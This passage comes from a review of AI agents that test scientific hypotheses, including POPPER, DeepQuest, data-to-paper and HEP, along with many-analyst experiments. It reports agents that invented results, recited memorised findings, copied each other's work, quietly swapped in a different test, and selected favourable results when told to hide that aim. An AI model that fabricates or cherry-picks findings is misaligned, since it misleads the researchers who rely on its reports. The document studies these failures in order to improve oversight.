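POPPER keeps its false positive rate close to the intended 10% and finds far more true hypotheses than the single agent. Fisher's test finds even more, but its false positive rate is two to three times as high.

POPPER's false positive rate is close to the 10% limit, but it should be much lower with so few tests, because the limit holds for any number of tests. With κ = 0.5 and valid p-values, a run of up to three tests would reach a total of 10 by chance in at most about 1.5% of cases, and a run of up to five tests in at most 3.5%. POPPER's rates were 10.3% with three tests and over 8% with five. Most of its false positives must therefore come from tests that break the assumptions. The formula is conservative enough to offset these errors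 when a fairly good model runs the tests.

A weaker model can push the false positive rate above the intended limit. With Claude Haiku 3.5, the rate on the interleukin-2 set was 78%, although the formula and the threshold were the same. With o1 it was 3.1%, but o1 found only 34% of the true hypotheses. Huang and colleagues chose these models in early 2025, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes. Anyone who changes the model should still measure the rate again, because it can't be derived from the theorem.

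In one false positive, the design agent proposed testing whether variants near the gene RAB39A affect immune traits related to interleukin-2. The execution agent instead looked up variants that affect RAB39A's own activity in neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, and converted their score into a tiny p-value. Shuffling can't prevent this mistake, since a shuffled column still contains all its extreme values. A reader could have caught it by comparing the proposal with the code.

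Shuffling removes the two problems that are hardest to detect. In a shuffled table, a gene no longer correlates with a pathway just because immune cells use both, and a model's memory of the real data is useless. The false positive rate on real hypotheses could therefore be considerably higher than 8–10%. To measure it, researchers would need real genes that correlate with interleukin-2 but don't regulate it. The experiments that identified the true hypotheses could help find such genes.

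Even if POPPER keeps its false positive rate at 10%, most of the hypotheses it accepts can be false when few of those it tests are true. Suppose a laboratory gives POPPER 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. At the rates for interleukin-2, POPPER would accept 58 true hypotheses and 74 false ones. Huang and colleagues warn about this and suggest stricter thresholds for large batches. The simplest correction for 100 hypotheses divides α by 100, which raises the total required to accept each one from 10 to 1,000.

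### The comparison with nine people

Huang and colleagues also gave interleukin-2 hypotheses to nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians. Each person did two of the 18 tasks, which were split evenly between true and false hypotheses. Participants could look up programming and statistics but not the answer to the biological question.

POPPER's false positive rate and power were close to theirs, and it finished 9.7 times faster. It also wrote 3.6 times as much code and ran 2.5 times as many statistical tests. Many of the tests were of the same kinds, such as correlations in gene activity and searches for interactions between proteins.

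The time saving is large enough to be convincing. The accuracy comparison is weak because each side had only nine false hypotheses. Even if one side had made no mistakes and the other four, the difference would not have been significant (p = 0.08). Two of the nine people also described themselves as beginners in analysing genetic data, and two as beginners in hypothesis testing. The study supports the claim that POPPER works like a typical analyst in this field on unfamiliar data, but it doesn't show that POPPER is as reliable.

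### A dementia system that tries again

*Agentic AI for automated hypothesis testing in Alzheimer's disease and related dementias* (Saichandran, Elzokm and colleagues, 2025) describes a Boston University system that has no such accounting. The system tests hypotheses on the records of 48,876 people from the National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center, with 750 variables on health, medication, memory tests and diagnoses.

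The system uses four agents, all running on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. A data preparation agent picks relevant variables and cleans them. A planning agent chooses the analysis, and a scientist agent writes and runs the code. A critic then decides whether the result rejects the null hypothesis, fails to reject it or shows that the question can't be answered with the data.

The risk arises because, according to the system's diagram, the agents try again when they fail to reject the null hypothesis. After a fixed number of rounds between the scientist and the critic, the planning agent receives a summary of the failures so far and writes a new plan, possibly with other variables or another test. A significant result that satisfies the critic ends the process.

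Under this rule the agents search for significance, and the method description includes no correction for the number of attempts. With a threshold of 0.05, at least one of five independent attempts at a false hypothesis would succeed 23% of the time. The real rate is probably lower because attempts that use the same people's data aren't fully independent. The system saves every conversation, code result and verdict, so a reader with the logs could count the attempts behind each acceptance, but the main text doesn't give those counts.

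### Drinking and dementia

In the published log, the agents examined the hypothesis that alcohol consumption is associated with increased dementia risk. They accepted it on the first attempt, so retrying can't explain the result. They tested whether each of five levels of drinking, from less than monthly to daily, was associated with progression to dementia, and all five tests gave p < 0.0001.

With this many people, even weak associations can produce such p-values. The log records the strength of each association as Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). The values were between 0.040 and 0.049, but in a sample of nearly 49,000, anything above about 0.009 is significant.

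Cramér's V also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether drinkers had more or less dementia than other people, and the log contains no dementia rates that would show this. The critic still recorded that the direction supports the hypothesis. If the five groups together include everyone in the analysis, they can't all have an above-average dementia rate. The agents also described a dose-response pattern, although the association was slightly weaker for daily drinkers than for people who drank a few times per week.

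The data preparation agent had selected age, sex and education, but the test used none of them. Age affects both drinking habits and dementia, so it could produce an association between them in either direction. The cleaning step may also have discarded valid answers, because it treated the code 0 as a missing value, along with 8, 9, 88 and 99, and in medical data 0 often stands for "no".

The log is about one page long and contains everything needed to raise these objections. A reader with some training in statistics could find most of them in a few minutes. Saichandran and colleagues note that the result agrees with earlier studies, which may well be true, but a correct conclusion is poor evidence that the agents tested it properly.

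### Controls that might be true

Lewis (2026), in *Agentic AI for Alzheimer's*, reports as the main results that the system verified 42 of 100 dementia hypotheses and correctly rejected 85% of negative controls. The first figure is right, but Lewis misreads the second. The system declared that the data could not test those controls, rather than rejecting them as false.

The table gives the averages over several runs of 100 hypotheses each. The last column leaves out the hypotheses that the system called untestable.

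| Hypotheses | People | Accepted | Not accepted | Not testable | Accepted, of those tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia | 100 | 10.4 | 31.6 | 58.0 | 25% |
| Dementia | 1,000 | 23.4 | 27.4 | 49.2 | 46% |
| Dementia | 10,000 | 35.4 | 21.6 | 43.0 | 62% |
| Dementia | 48,876 | 42.0 | 16.6 | 41.4 | 72% |
| Controls | 48,876 | 7.6 | 7.2 | 85.2 | 51% |

A chart in the paper gives 84.2 untestable controls instead of 85.2, but only 85.2 makes the three outcomes add up to 100.

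The system accepted 51% of the controls it tested. If all of them were false, this would be the false positive rate, about ten times the nominal 5%. But the controls were ordinary medical hypotheses from outside dementia research, and some are true. One of the examples, that obesity increases the risk of sleep apnoea, is well established. The actual false positive rate among the tested controls could therefore be anything from zero to 51%.

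Lewis gives examples that would have made better controls, such as a link between favourite colour and memory scores. The paper's main text includes none of them, and the two controls it gives as examples are both plausible medical claims.

The control experiment tests whether the agents notice missing data, and they usually do. But they may also report data as missing when it is available. Saichandran and colleagues selected dementia hypotheses that fit the available variables and excluded those that needed other kinds of data, yet the system called 41% of the selected hypotheses untestable. Either the selection was less strict than described, or the agents gave up on hypotheses they could have tested. Comparing a sample of these verdicts with the list of variables would show which.

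Acceptances rose with the number of people, as one would expect, since larger samples give tests more power. The additional acceptances may still be wrong, because a confounded association also becomes significant in a large enough sample.

The researchers could easily run a negative control by shuffling the dementia diagnoses among the participants and giving the system the same 100 hypotheses. If it tested 59 of them at the 0.05 level, with one attempt at each, it should accept about three. A much larger number would reveal the effect of repeated attempts. Shuffling alone would miss an agent that never adjusts for age, so the researchers could also add false hypotheses that confounding makes plausible, such as that years since leaving school cause dementia independently of age.

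### Checking a finding in other people

*DeepQuest* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a dementia research system that reads review articles, turns open questions into hypotheses and tests them on OASIS-3, a public collection of brain scans and clinical records. The core hypothesis stays fixed, and the design of an analysis can't change while an agent repairs the code. But a planning agent can revise the design between rounds after seeing the results, for up to three rounds. An audit checks whether the code and the conclusions match the design.

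The main result is a "scientific finding rate" of 95%, or 40 of 42 hypotheses. This is the share of hypotheses for which a language model judged the evidence sufficient and then classified the result as new, an extension of earlier work or a rediscovery. It doesn't measure how many conclusions were correct. The evaluation included no negative controls, so a system that regularly found convincing patterns in noise could also score well.

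The judgement of which results are new also varies with the model and the set of papers used for comparison. The model labelled 20 results as candidate new discoveries when it compared them with 200 papers, and 13 when it compared them with 4,604. A different model labelled 33 when it used the 200 papers.

Jiang and colleagues also ran the Boston system and obtained findings for 5 of 11 hypotheses, with another 5 classed as uncertain. There were only 11 hypotheses, and they differed from those given to DeepQuest, so the comparison provides little evidence about which system is more reliable.

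The better evidence comes from three findings that Jiang and colleagues checked in separate groups of patients. One is that people with newly recorded psychiatric symptoms, such as anxiety or apathy, are more likely to develop dementia later. Jiang and colleagues excluded the first two years after the symptoms appeared, which makes it less likely that undetected dementia had caused them. In OASIS-3, people with symptoms developed dementia at 2.5 times the rate of people without them (95% interval 1.5 to 4.1). In ADNI, another long-running study, the rate was 3.3 times as high (1.4 to 7.7), based on 29 cases.

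Testing on new patients solves the problem of repeated attempts more directly than a formula can, provided the researchers fix the analysis first. However often the agents revised their design on OASIS-3, they couldn't have fitted it to chance patterns in ADNI. The ADNI interval implies a p-value of about 0.005, which POPPER's formula would convert to an e-value of about 7. This is good support from a single test, but it doesn't reach POPPER's threshold of 10 by itself.

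The details were less consistent between the two studies. In OASIS-3, the risk was highest for people with symptoms at both the current and an earlier visit, but ADNI did not show the same ordering. Another of the three findings was that people with more tau protein in the outer brain declined faster. This link appeared in both studies on a clinical rating, but on a standard memory and thinking test it was significant only in OASIS-3.

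Jiang and colleagues chose these three cases from 42, so the cases don't show how many of the other findings would pass the same check. Repeating the analysis in a second group of patients also can't correct a mistaken interpretation. If frailty caused both the psychiatric symptoms and the dementia, the association would appear in ADNI for the same reason as in OASIS-3.

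## Tracing numbers and beliefs: data-to-paper and the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol

A reader who wants to know how many tests an agent tried, or where one of its numbers came from, usually has to search a log. Two systems are designed to make this easier by giving the record a fixed structure. Data-to-paper, from 2024, links the numbers in a finished paper to the code that produced them. The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol (HEP), from July 2026, records the probability an agent assigns to each hypothesis and the evidence that changed that probability.

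### From a dataset to a paper in 17 steps

*Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024) describes data-to-paper, a system that Roy Kishony's group at the Technion in Israel built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The user supplies a dataset, a description of it and, optionally, a research goal. The system takes its agents through 17 steps, including exploring the data, choosing a hypothesis, planning the test, writing the code, making tables and writing each section of the paper. A run takes about an hour.

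Each step is a separate conversation in which the model receives only selected outputs of earlier steps. A program checks the new output against fixed rules and reports any faults to the model. In some steps, a second model then reviews the output. In copilot mode a person can comment at every step, while in autopilot mode the person only watches and approves.

The system can replay a run from its saved logs and produce the same paper, but a fresh run on the same data will produce different analyses and a different paper. In the conversations, the program writes some of the short acknowledgements attributed to the model. In the coding steps, it also deletes older corrections as new ones arrive, so an earlier correction may no longer be available to the model.

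### One number, from sentence to source line

Suppose a paper on exercise and diabetes states that the odds of diabetes among active people are 0.78 times those among inactive people. The numbers here are invented, but the steps are the ones data-to-paper uses:

1. The reader clicks on 0.78 and arrives at an appendix called "Notes". It gives the formula exp(−0.25) and explains that this converts a regression coefficient into an odds ratio.
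2. The −0.25 in the formula links to a cell in one of the paper's tables.
3. The table links to the output file it came from.
4. The output file links to the lines of Python that created it, where the reader finds a regression of diabetes on exercise, age, smoking and education.

To make this possible, the program gives every number a unique label before the model writes the Results section. The model must attach the right label to each number it uses. If it needs a converted value, it writes a formula with labelled inputs, and the program does the arithmetic. Another check confirms that every number in the section has a link and matches its label. If a value is missing, the model must write "[unknown]" rather than invent a number, and this ends the run.

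The check prevents copying errors but doesn't test whether the sentence around a number is true. If the model wrote that 0.78 was the odds ratio for eating fruit, the number would still match its label. The check would also accept 10^(−0.25), or 0.56, as the odds ratio, because the input is correct and only the formula is wrong. A reader who follows the links can find both mistakes quickly, which is an improvement given how often Alfaqeeh and colleagues found misattributed numbers in agents' papers.

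### How often the papers were wrong

In the final version of the study, published in *NEJM AI* in December 2024, Ifargan and colleagues read every paper and its code and counted the papers with major errors. The agents chose their own hypotheses in the first three rows of the table and received the goal of a published study in the others.

| Data and task | Papers written on autopilot | Papers with major errors |
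|---|---|---|
| Health survey on diabetes | 5 | 1 |
| Twitter links between members of Congress | 5 | 1 |
| Coronavirus infections in healthcare workers | 4 | 4 |
| Effects of a new treatment guideline for newborns | 10 | 1 or 2 |
| Predicting breathing-tube depth in children, full goal | 10 | 9 |
| The same, with fewer prediction models to compare | 10 for each of two versions | 1 or 2 in each |

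The fourth row has a range because two papers misinterpreted their results, but only one of them reached a wrong overall conclusion.

The infection data came in two files with uneven time intervals for each person, and the agents incorrectly merged the files or combined the intervals. A human had to make about 15 short comments to get a correct paper. For the breathing-tube study, a few brief comments per run were enough, and all three papers written this way were accurate.

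Ifargan and colleagues conclude that the system is reliable in 80–90% of cases for simple goals, but this is a rough estimate. Two failures in ten papers are compatible with a true failure rate from 3% to 56%, and the people who graded the papers had also built the system. The three successes with human help are even weaker evidence of how often such help would work. The helpers also had a published study to compare with, and Ifargan and colleagues point out that the result depends heavily on the helper's expertise. The models are long out of date, so current ones would probably do better on the same tasks.

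The links would not have exposed these errors by themselves. In the ten papers on the two simple datasets, every table correctly showed the results of the analysis. One of the two flawed papers used a wrong analysis, and the other drew conclusions that its sound analysis didn't support, so every number in both could have been correctly linked. Ifargan and colleagues also produced most of the papers before they added the links, so the error rates don't show whether links help readers find mistakes.

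As the breathing-tube task grew broader, the agents needed more rounds of correction to finish the code, and the error rate rose too. The number of rounds in the record may therefore be a useful warning. A reader could check it first and spend more time on papers that needed many.

### A registry of hypotheses

Data-to-paper's links start from the finished paper, so they don't lead to hypotheses that the agents abandoned. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, designed the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol (HEP) to record abandoned hypotheses too. They cite an analysis of agents' logs in which agents ignored evidence in about two-thirds of cases and revised a refuted belief in only about a quarter.

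HEP is an add-on for a single agent. The agent uses its normal tools for calculations, but manages its hypotheses through seven operations on a registry:

| Operation | What the agent does | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| propose_hypothesis | Registers a statement, a prediction that it can test and a starting belief | Must give a reason for the belief |
| attach_evidence | Adds a result and states a new belief | For calculations and analyses, must certify that the setup and result are sound, or the belief stays the same |
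| refine_hypothesis | Creates a changed version of a hypothesis | The original must have evidence or a verdict |
| merge_hypotheses | Combines several hypotheses on the same question | Same as for refining |
| transition_hypothesis | Changes a hypothesis's status | "Supported" needs a belief of at least 0.8, "refuted" at most 0.2 |
| list_hypotheses, get_hypothesis | Reads the registry | None |

A belief is the probability the agent currently assigns to a hypothesis being true. Each hypothesis has an identifier and one of five statuses: proposed, under test, supported, refuted, or dormant. A hypothesis is dormant if the agent can't test it further or has replaced it with a better version. The agent must give the reason.

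The registry adds every step to the hypothesis's event log and never overwrites an entry. Each entry includes a hash, a short code calculated from the contents of the previous entry. If someone later edits an old entry, it no longer matches the hash stored in the next one. Someone who controls the whole file could still hide an edit by recalculating the later hashes, unless a copy of the latest hash is kept elsewhere.

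### Sixteen explanations for one pattern

In one of the published tasks, the agent studied dioxides, compounds with two oxygen atoms for each atom of another element. It used a machine-learned potential, a model that estimates the energy of an arrangement of atoms. The agent had to find out which of seven crystal structures had the lowest estimated energy for each compound, and why. It needed hypotheses to explain the pattern across compounds, although running the model for a single compound is routine.

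In the run that Takahara and Mizoguchi show in detail, the agent used GPT-5.5. It registered 16 hypotheses and closed them all as supported, refuted or dormant. Near the end it merged four hypotheses into a candidate rule, and merged that with others into a final rule with a belief of 0.97. In this rule, carbon and sulphur come first because they form molecules, then selenium and tellurium because of their unshared electron pairs, then a group of heavy metals that tend to adopt the structure of the mineral fluorite. For the remaining elements, the rule uses the size of the metal ion.

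The agent checked the rule by predicting the structures of compounds it had not yet examined. Takahara and Mizoguchi don't report how many predictions were right. They caution that the rule describes how this particular software behaves, and real crystals may behave differently.

The log is most informative about failures. In another task, on crystals with two kinds of metal atom, the agent proposed that a well-known electronic effect determines how the metals arrange themselves. Its belief in this hypothesis fell from 0.50 to 0.14 after testing, and its belief in a refined version fell from 0.58 to 0.18. These failures led the agent to examine a different set of atoms in the crystal, which became an exception in the final rule. A reader of only the final report might propose the same electronic effect again.

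### How much is a belief of 0.97 worth?

In HEP, the agent chooses its beliefs and the registry only enforces the thresholds, so an agent can close a hypothesis as supported simply by stating a belief of 0.8. In POPPER, by contrast, a formula sets the running total. Nobody has tested whether HEP hypotheses with a belief of 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time.

A reader can at least work out how much weight the agent gave a result. After a single result, the agent lowered the probability of one refuted hypothesis from 0.35 to 0.16, which lowers the odds (the probability divided by one minus the probability) from 0.54 to 0.19. This means the agent treated the result as about 2.8 times as likely if the hypothesis was false as if it was true. The reader can open the result and judge whether it deserves that much weight.

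The beliefs of merged hypotheses look too high to me. On average, new hypotheses started at 0.35, refined ones at 0.70 and merged ones at 0.81. Takahara and Mizoguchi consider this consistent, since merged hypotheses build on more evidence. But a rule that combines several claims can't be more probable than its least probable part. If the dioxide rule had four independent parts with a probability of 0.9 each, the whole rule would have a probability of 0.66. To reach 0.97, each part would need more than 0.99. The 0.97 could still be right, because merging can make the original claims weaker, and so more probable, by adding exceptions, and because the tests on new compounds were evidence for the rule as a whole, but it needs a better justification than the beliefs of the parts.

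A merged hypothesis that starts at 0.81 also meets the threshold for "supported" before the agent tests it. The published rules include no minimum amount of new evidence for that verdict. Across the three tasks, every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended as supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the agent may not have tested these hypotheses severely enough.

The certificate for sound evidence has the same weakness as the beliefs, because the agent issues it for its own work. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest replacing it with automatic checks or a separate auditor.

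### Compared with an agent that plans

Takahara and Mizoguchi also gave the dioxide task to a planning agent with the same model and calculation tools. It made a plan, carried it out and revised it. They ran each agent three times and sorted its steps into types such as proposing, testing and updating a belief.

The planning agent spent 83% of these steps on tests and none on updating beliefs, while the HEP agent moved from evidence to a belief update 78% of the time. This difference is partly due to the design of the comparison, because HEP has an operation that attaches evidence and records a new belief together, and the planning agent had no such operation. The planning agent may have changed its assessment without stating a probability. Takahara and Mizoguchi note that instructions to state beliefs might have had a similar effect.

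The experiment therefore shows that an agent will use the registry when it has one. It doesn't show that the HEP agent reasoned better, because Takahara and Mizoguchi did not compare the accuracy of the two agents' answers.

They also repeated the task with weaker models, three runs for each:

| Model | Hypotheses per run | Generations of refined or merged hypotheses | Share of completely new hypotheses | Hypotheses left open |
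|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.7 | 4.7 | 25% | None |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.7 | 1.7 | 53% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0 | 0.7 | 62% | None in two runs, all in the third |

The weaker models could use the individual operations but rarely developed a hypothesis over several generations. The table mainly shows how fully each model used the protocol, since more hypotheses don't necessarily mean better science.

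In the failed GPT-4.1 run, the agent proposed three hypotheses and ran calculations but never attached any results. The registry can prevent an agent from deleting evidence but can't force it to add any, so an agent could run five tests and attach only the one that worked. To detect this, a reader has to compare the registry with the saved scripts and tool calls.

### What each trail can answer

The two records answer different questions about the same piece of research.

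| Question | Data-to-paper | HEP |
|---|---|---|
| Which lines of code produced this number? | Follow the links | Search the saved scripts |
| Did the agent convert the number before reporting it? | Read the Notes appendix | Search the scripts and the report |
| Which other explanations did the agent consider? | Search the conversations | List the hypotheses |
| Why did the agent drop a hypothesis? | Search the conversations | Read the evidence and the stated reasons |
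| Did the hypothesis come before the result? | Compare steps in the log | Compare entries in the event log |

The failed brain-tumour analysis in VERITAS illustrates the difference. With data-to-paper's links, a reader could click the coefficient of −0.137 and reach the regression that adjusted for tumour grade. HEP would show how far the non-significant result lowered the agent's belief and why. Neither system would reveal that the adjustment was a mistake. VERITAS saves the files needed to answer both kinds of question, but the reader has to make most of the connections.

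PROV, a general standard for describing where things come from, could hold both kinds of link. The World Wide Web Consortium published it in 2013. Its three basic types are entities, such as files; activities, such as running a script; and agents, which here means any person, organisation or program responsible for an activity. A researcher could use PROV to record that a results file "was generated by" a script run, which "used" a patient table and "was associated with" a statistician.

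PROV predates language-model agents and has no types for prompts or model responses. PROV-AGENT, an extension from 2025, adds them. A record can then connect a results file to the tool call that produced it, the model response that requested the call, and the prompt behind that response. Using this shared format would let the same software read records from different systems. Developers would still have to define their own types for hypotheses and beliefs, and any step that nobody recorded would still be missing.

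### The dispute over a CRISPR-like enzyme system

People can influence a result before the recorded run begins. In a minor example from data-to-paper's evaluation, Ifargan and colleagues restarted one autopilot run three times because the agents kept choosing a goal too similar to earlier ones. They also improved the dataset descriptions after pilot runs. They disclose both interventions, but a reader of the finished paper would not learn of either from its links.

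The same issue is central to a dispute over a discovery Anthropic announced in September 2026. Agents running its model Claude found an unusual group of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, in large viruses that infect bacteria. A series of repeated DNA units, each about 200 letters long, lies next to the enzyme's gene. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system used in modern gene editing. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reports that the search used around 950 agents and that the system's function is unknown. The agents identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20 for further study, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026).

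Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) states that Claude made the discovery autonomously, with "only high-level direction from our scientists". The company's paper on the finding, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, gives some evidence for this. It cites session transcripts in which Claude examined the DNA directly and recognised the unusual repeats. It also reports signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA, which would explain how Claude could notice the pattern without being told.

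Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputes that account. Hunt's CNN report, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), quotes him as calling the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre does not allege deliberate copying and thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic says that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't access them, according to a New York Times article reprinted in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

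To judge how far people guided the search, an outsider would need every instruction the agents received, including those from earlier and unsuccessful runs. Researchers can use a failed run to write better instructions for the next, and the transcript of the successful run won't show where the improvement came from. It would also help to know who reduced the 3,500 candidates to 20 and who singled out this system. Yoon and colleagues write that they chose reverse transcriptases as the test case, so people had picked the enzyme family before the agents started. Whether that counts as "high-level direction" depends partly on the definition, but notes on why they chose this family would show whether they already expected to find something like the repeats.

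Checking whether the agents drew on earlier work requires different records. A search of Claude's training data for the Copenhagen team's sequences and descriptions could test whether the model had learned about them. Access logs could show whether anyone at Anthropic had opened the team's conversations, and the agents' tool calls would show which databases and papers they consulted. The dates of the Copenhagen conversations could establish what the team knew and when, but not that the information reached Anthropic's agents. Two groups searching similar DNA databases can find the same thing independently.

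If Anthropic's statement is accurate, it rules out the two most direct routes from the Copenhagen conversations to the discovery. It doesn't address Mestre's preferred explanation, so the most useful records to examine are the instructions and the notes on choosing the enzyme family. Anthropic holds almost all of these records, and an independent examiner would need its permission to settle the matter.

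## Many agents, one dataset, different conclusions

In a 2018 experiment, twenty-nine teams of researchers analysed the same football dataset to find out whether referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, cite the experiment as a landmark and attribute the disagreement to reasonable decisions, such as which data to exclude, what to adjust for and which statistical model to fit, rather than to errors. A perfect record of one team's work would have explained how that team reached its answer, but it would not have shown that other competent teams reached a different one.

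Experiments with many human teams take months or years to organise. Agents can do the same work in hours, and an experimenter can change their instructions while keeping everything else the same.

### Nearly 5,000 analyses of three datasets

Bertran and colleagues gave agents the football data and two other datasets. One came from a randomised trial of AI assistance for programmers, and the hypothesis was that the assistance makes tasks take longer. The other came from American election surveys, and the hypothesis was that people who watch more television news hold policy views that fit their ideology more closely.

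For each hypothesis, Bertran and colleagues fixed the quantity to estimate, such as the difference in the probability of a red card. Otherwise two agents might seem to disagree only because one reported a difference and the other a ratio. The agents decided how to clean the data, what to adjust for, which model to fit and how to calculate the uncertainty. Each agent ran on one of four language models, two from the Claude 4.5 family and two from the Qwen3 family, and received one of five sets of instructions, called personas.

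| Persona | Instruction | Runs rejected by the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | The hypothesis is probably false | 21% |
| Standard | Neutral | 23% |
| Positive | The hypothesis is true, and a paper for a top journal depends on it | 22% |
| Confirmation-seeking | Search many analyses and present the most supportive one that is defensible | 53% |
| Strongly confirmation-seeking | The same, but maximise the support at any cost and keep this aim out of the report | 57% |

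The auditor, another agent, read the full transcript of each run, including the code and its output. Bertran and colleagues added it because some agents in pilot runs had invented their results and others had recited the published football findings from memory. The auditor passed 3,303 of 4,946 runs.

Even the runs that passed disagreed. For the election surveys, their estimates ranged from negative to positive. Every agent had the same data, so chance differences between samples can't explain this. The runs differed in a few identifiable choices:

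- **Election surveys:** how many variables to adjust for, which regression method to use, how to calculate standard errors and how to combine survey years.
- **Programming trial:** how to model differences between programmers, what to do with zeros and what to adjust for.
- **Football:** whether to use a linear or a logistic model, how to group observations when calculating standard errors, and how to handle the rarity of red cards.

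Agents' conclusions changed a great deal when they were told to search for support, but only modestly when they were told the hypothesis was plausible or implausible. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher with the strongly confirmation-seeking persona than with the negative one, by 34 percentage points for the election surveys and 66 for the programming trial. It is unclear whether these figures cover all runs or only those that passed the audit, among which the gap was narrower. The strongest instructions also include "I DONT CARE HOW", which few researchers would write, so the figures are closer to a worst case than to everyday use.

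Detailed plans seem to reduce the spread of agents' estimates. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one of the 29 human teams, and let them depart from it where they saw good reason, the estimates clustered around that team's result. This was only one test, but it supports using a detailed analysis plan like the one in VERITAS.

### One market, 150 agents

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, modelled their experiment on a study in which 164 human teams tested six hypotheses about a financial market. In March 2026, they gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading data for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index. Each agent had to choose how to measure six features of the market and estimate how much each feature had changed per year. The agents worked in isolated containers because agents in trial runs without isolation had found and copied one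 another's output. The experiment took about 25 hours and cost $1,558, whereas the human study took the equivalent of 27 years of work.

The table shows the width of the range that contains the middle half of the estimates, in percentage points per year. The last column gives this width within groups of agents that made the same choice.

| Feature of the market | Most influential choice | All agents | Agents with the same choice |
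|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency (how unpredictable price changes are) | Keep or ignore the sign of the measure | 2.43 | 1.45 to 2.73 |
| Quoted spread (gap between the best buying and selling prices) | Logarithms or original values | 0.43 | 0.003 to 0.11 |
| Realised spread (what traders who quote those prices earn) | How to weight trades | 5.28 | 1.26 to 3.26 |
| Volume | Dollars or shares | 10.69 | 0.11 to 0.25 |
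| Volatility | Logarithms or original values | 0.54 | 0.005 to 0.12 |
| Price impact (how far a trade moves the price) | Which measure to use | 10.34 | 1.35 to 6.98 |

"Volume" can mean dollars traded or shares traded, and almost all of the disagreement about it came from which one the agents measured. Agents that counted dollars typically found a rise of 6.1% a year, and agents that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. All 150 estimates were statistically significant. Both answers can be right, because dollar volume is the number of shares multiplied by their price, and the price rose.

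The choices also depended on the model. For efficiency, 87% of the Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents used one family of measures, and every Opus 4.6 agent used another. When Gao and Xiao repeated the first stage with 35 of OpenAI's Codex agents, 34 measured volume by counting shares, and the spread for volume shrank from 10.69 points to 1.69. A researcher who used only Codex would have seen near-unanimous agreement that volume fell, but that agreement may only reflect the agents' tendency to choose the same measure.

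Next, two other agents reviewed each report, and the agent that wrote it revised it. In response to the reviews, 42% of the agents changed a measure, but the interquartile range of the estimates changed by less than 11% for every hypothesis. Revised estimates were slightly more likely to move away from the median than towards it.

In the last stage, each agent read the five top-rated reports and revised its own again. Among agents that ended up using the same measure, the spread often fell by 80–99%. Gao and Xiao attribute this largely to imitation. For the volume hypothesis, 87% of the agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. A convincing argument for one measure should have moved most agents in the same direction. Because agents switched in both directions, the spread across all agents did not shrink for every hypothesis.

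Agent teams that discuss their work until they agree face the same risk. Their agreement is better evidence if each agent commits to an analysis before seeing the others' conclusions.

### Stable estimates, movable verdicts

A third experiment found much more stability. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each on data from an earlier study in which 73 human teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Claude Code fitted an average of 53 statistical models per run, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 per team in a random sample of 20 human teams.

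The agents' estimates were close to the human ones. On the four survey questions at the centre of the original debate, only one of eight comparisons between agents and humans showed a significant difference, though this doesn't prove the estimates are equivalent. The agents also reached similar conclusions to the human teams. Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs and Codex in 3 of 20, compared with 8 of 72 human teams.

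Alizadeh and colleagues then told the agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy. The agents changed many of their methods, but the average estimate and the verdicts changed little. But when told to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, Claude Code supported it in 18 of 20 runs instead of 2, although the overall distribution of its estimates barely changed. The number of Codex runs supporting the hypothesis rose only from 3 to 5.

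Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change in Claude Code to missing decision rules. Without the new instruction, 11 or 12 of its 20 plans (the paper gives both numbers) included a rule set in advance for what would count as support, such as four significant negative results out of six. With the instruction, only 8 did.

Their own counts suggest this is at most part of the explanation. At least 10 of the 12 runs without a rule ended in support. Since 18 runs did so in total, at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule must have too. A rule offers little protection if the agent that writes and applies it has also been told which answer to favour. The fixed rule behind the VERITAS evidence labels avoids this problem.

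### Why the studies seem to disagree

These results differ partly because the studies measure different things. Alizadeh and colleagues compare all the estimates an agent produces in a run. If an agent fits 53 models and bases its conclusion on the three most favourable, that selection doesn't change the distribution of all 53 estimates. Bertran and colleagues compare one main estimate per run, so the same selection would change that estimate.

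The agents' estimates can be consistent with the human estimates and still disagree a lot with one another, because the human estimates varied widely. In Codex's ordinary runs, 23% of the estimates were significantly negative and 16% were significantly positive.

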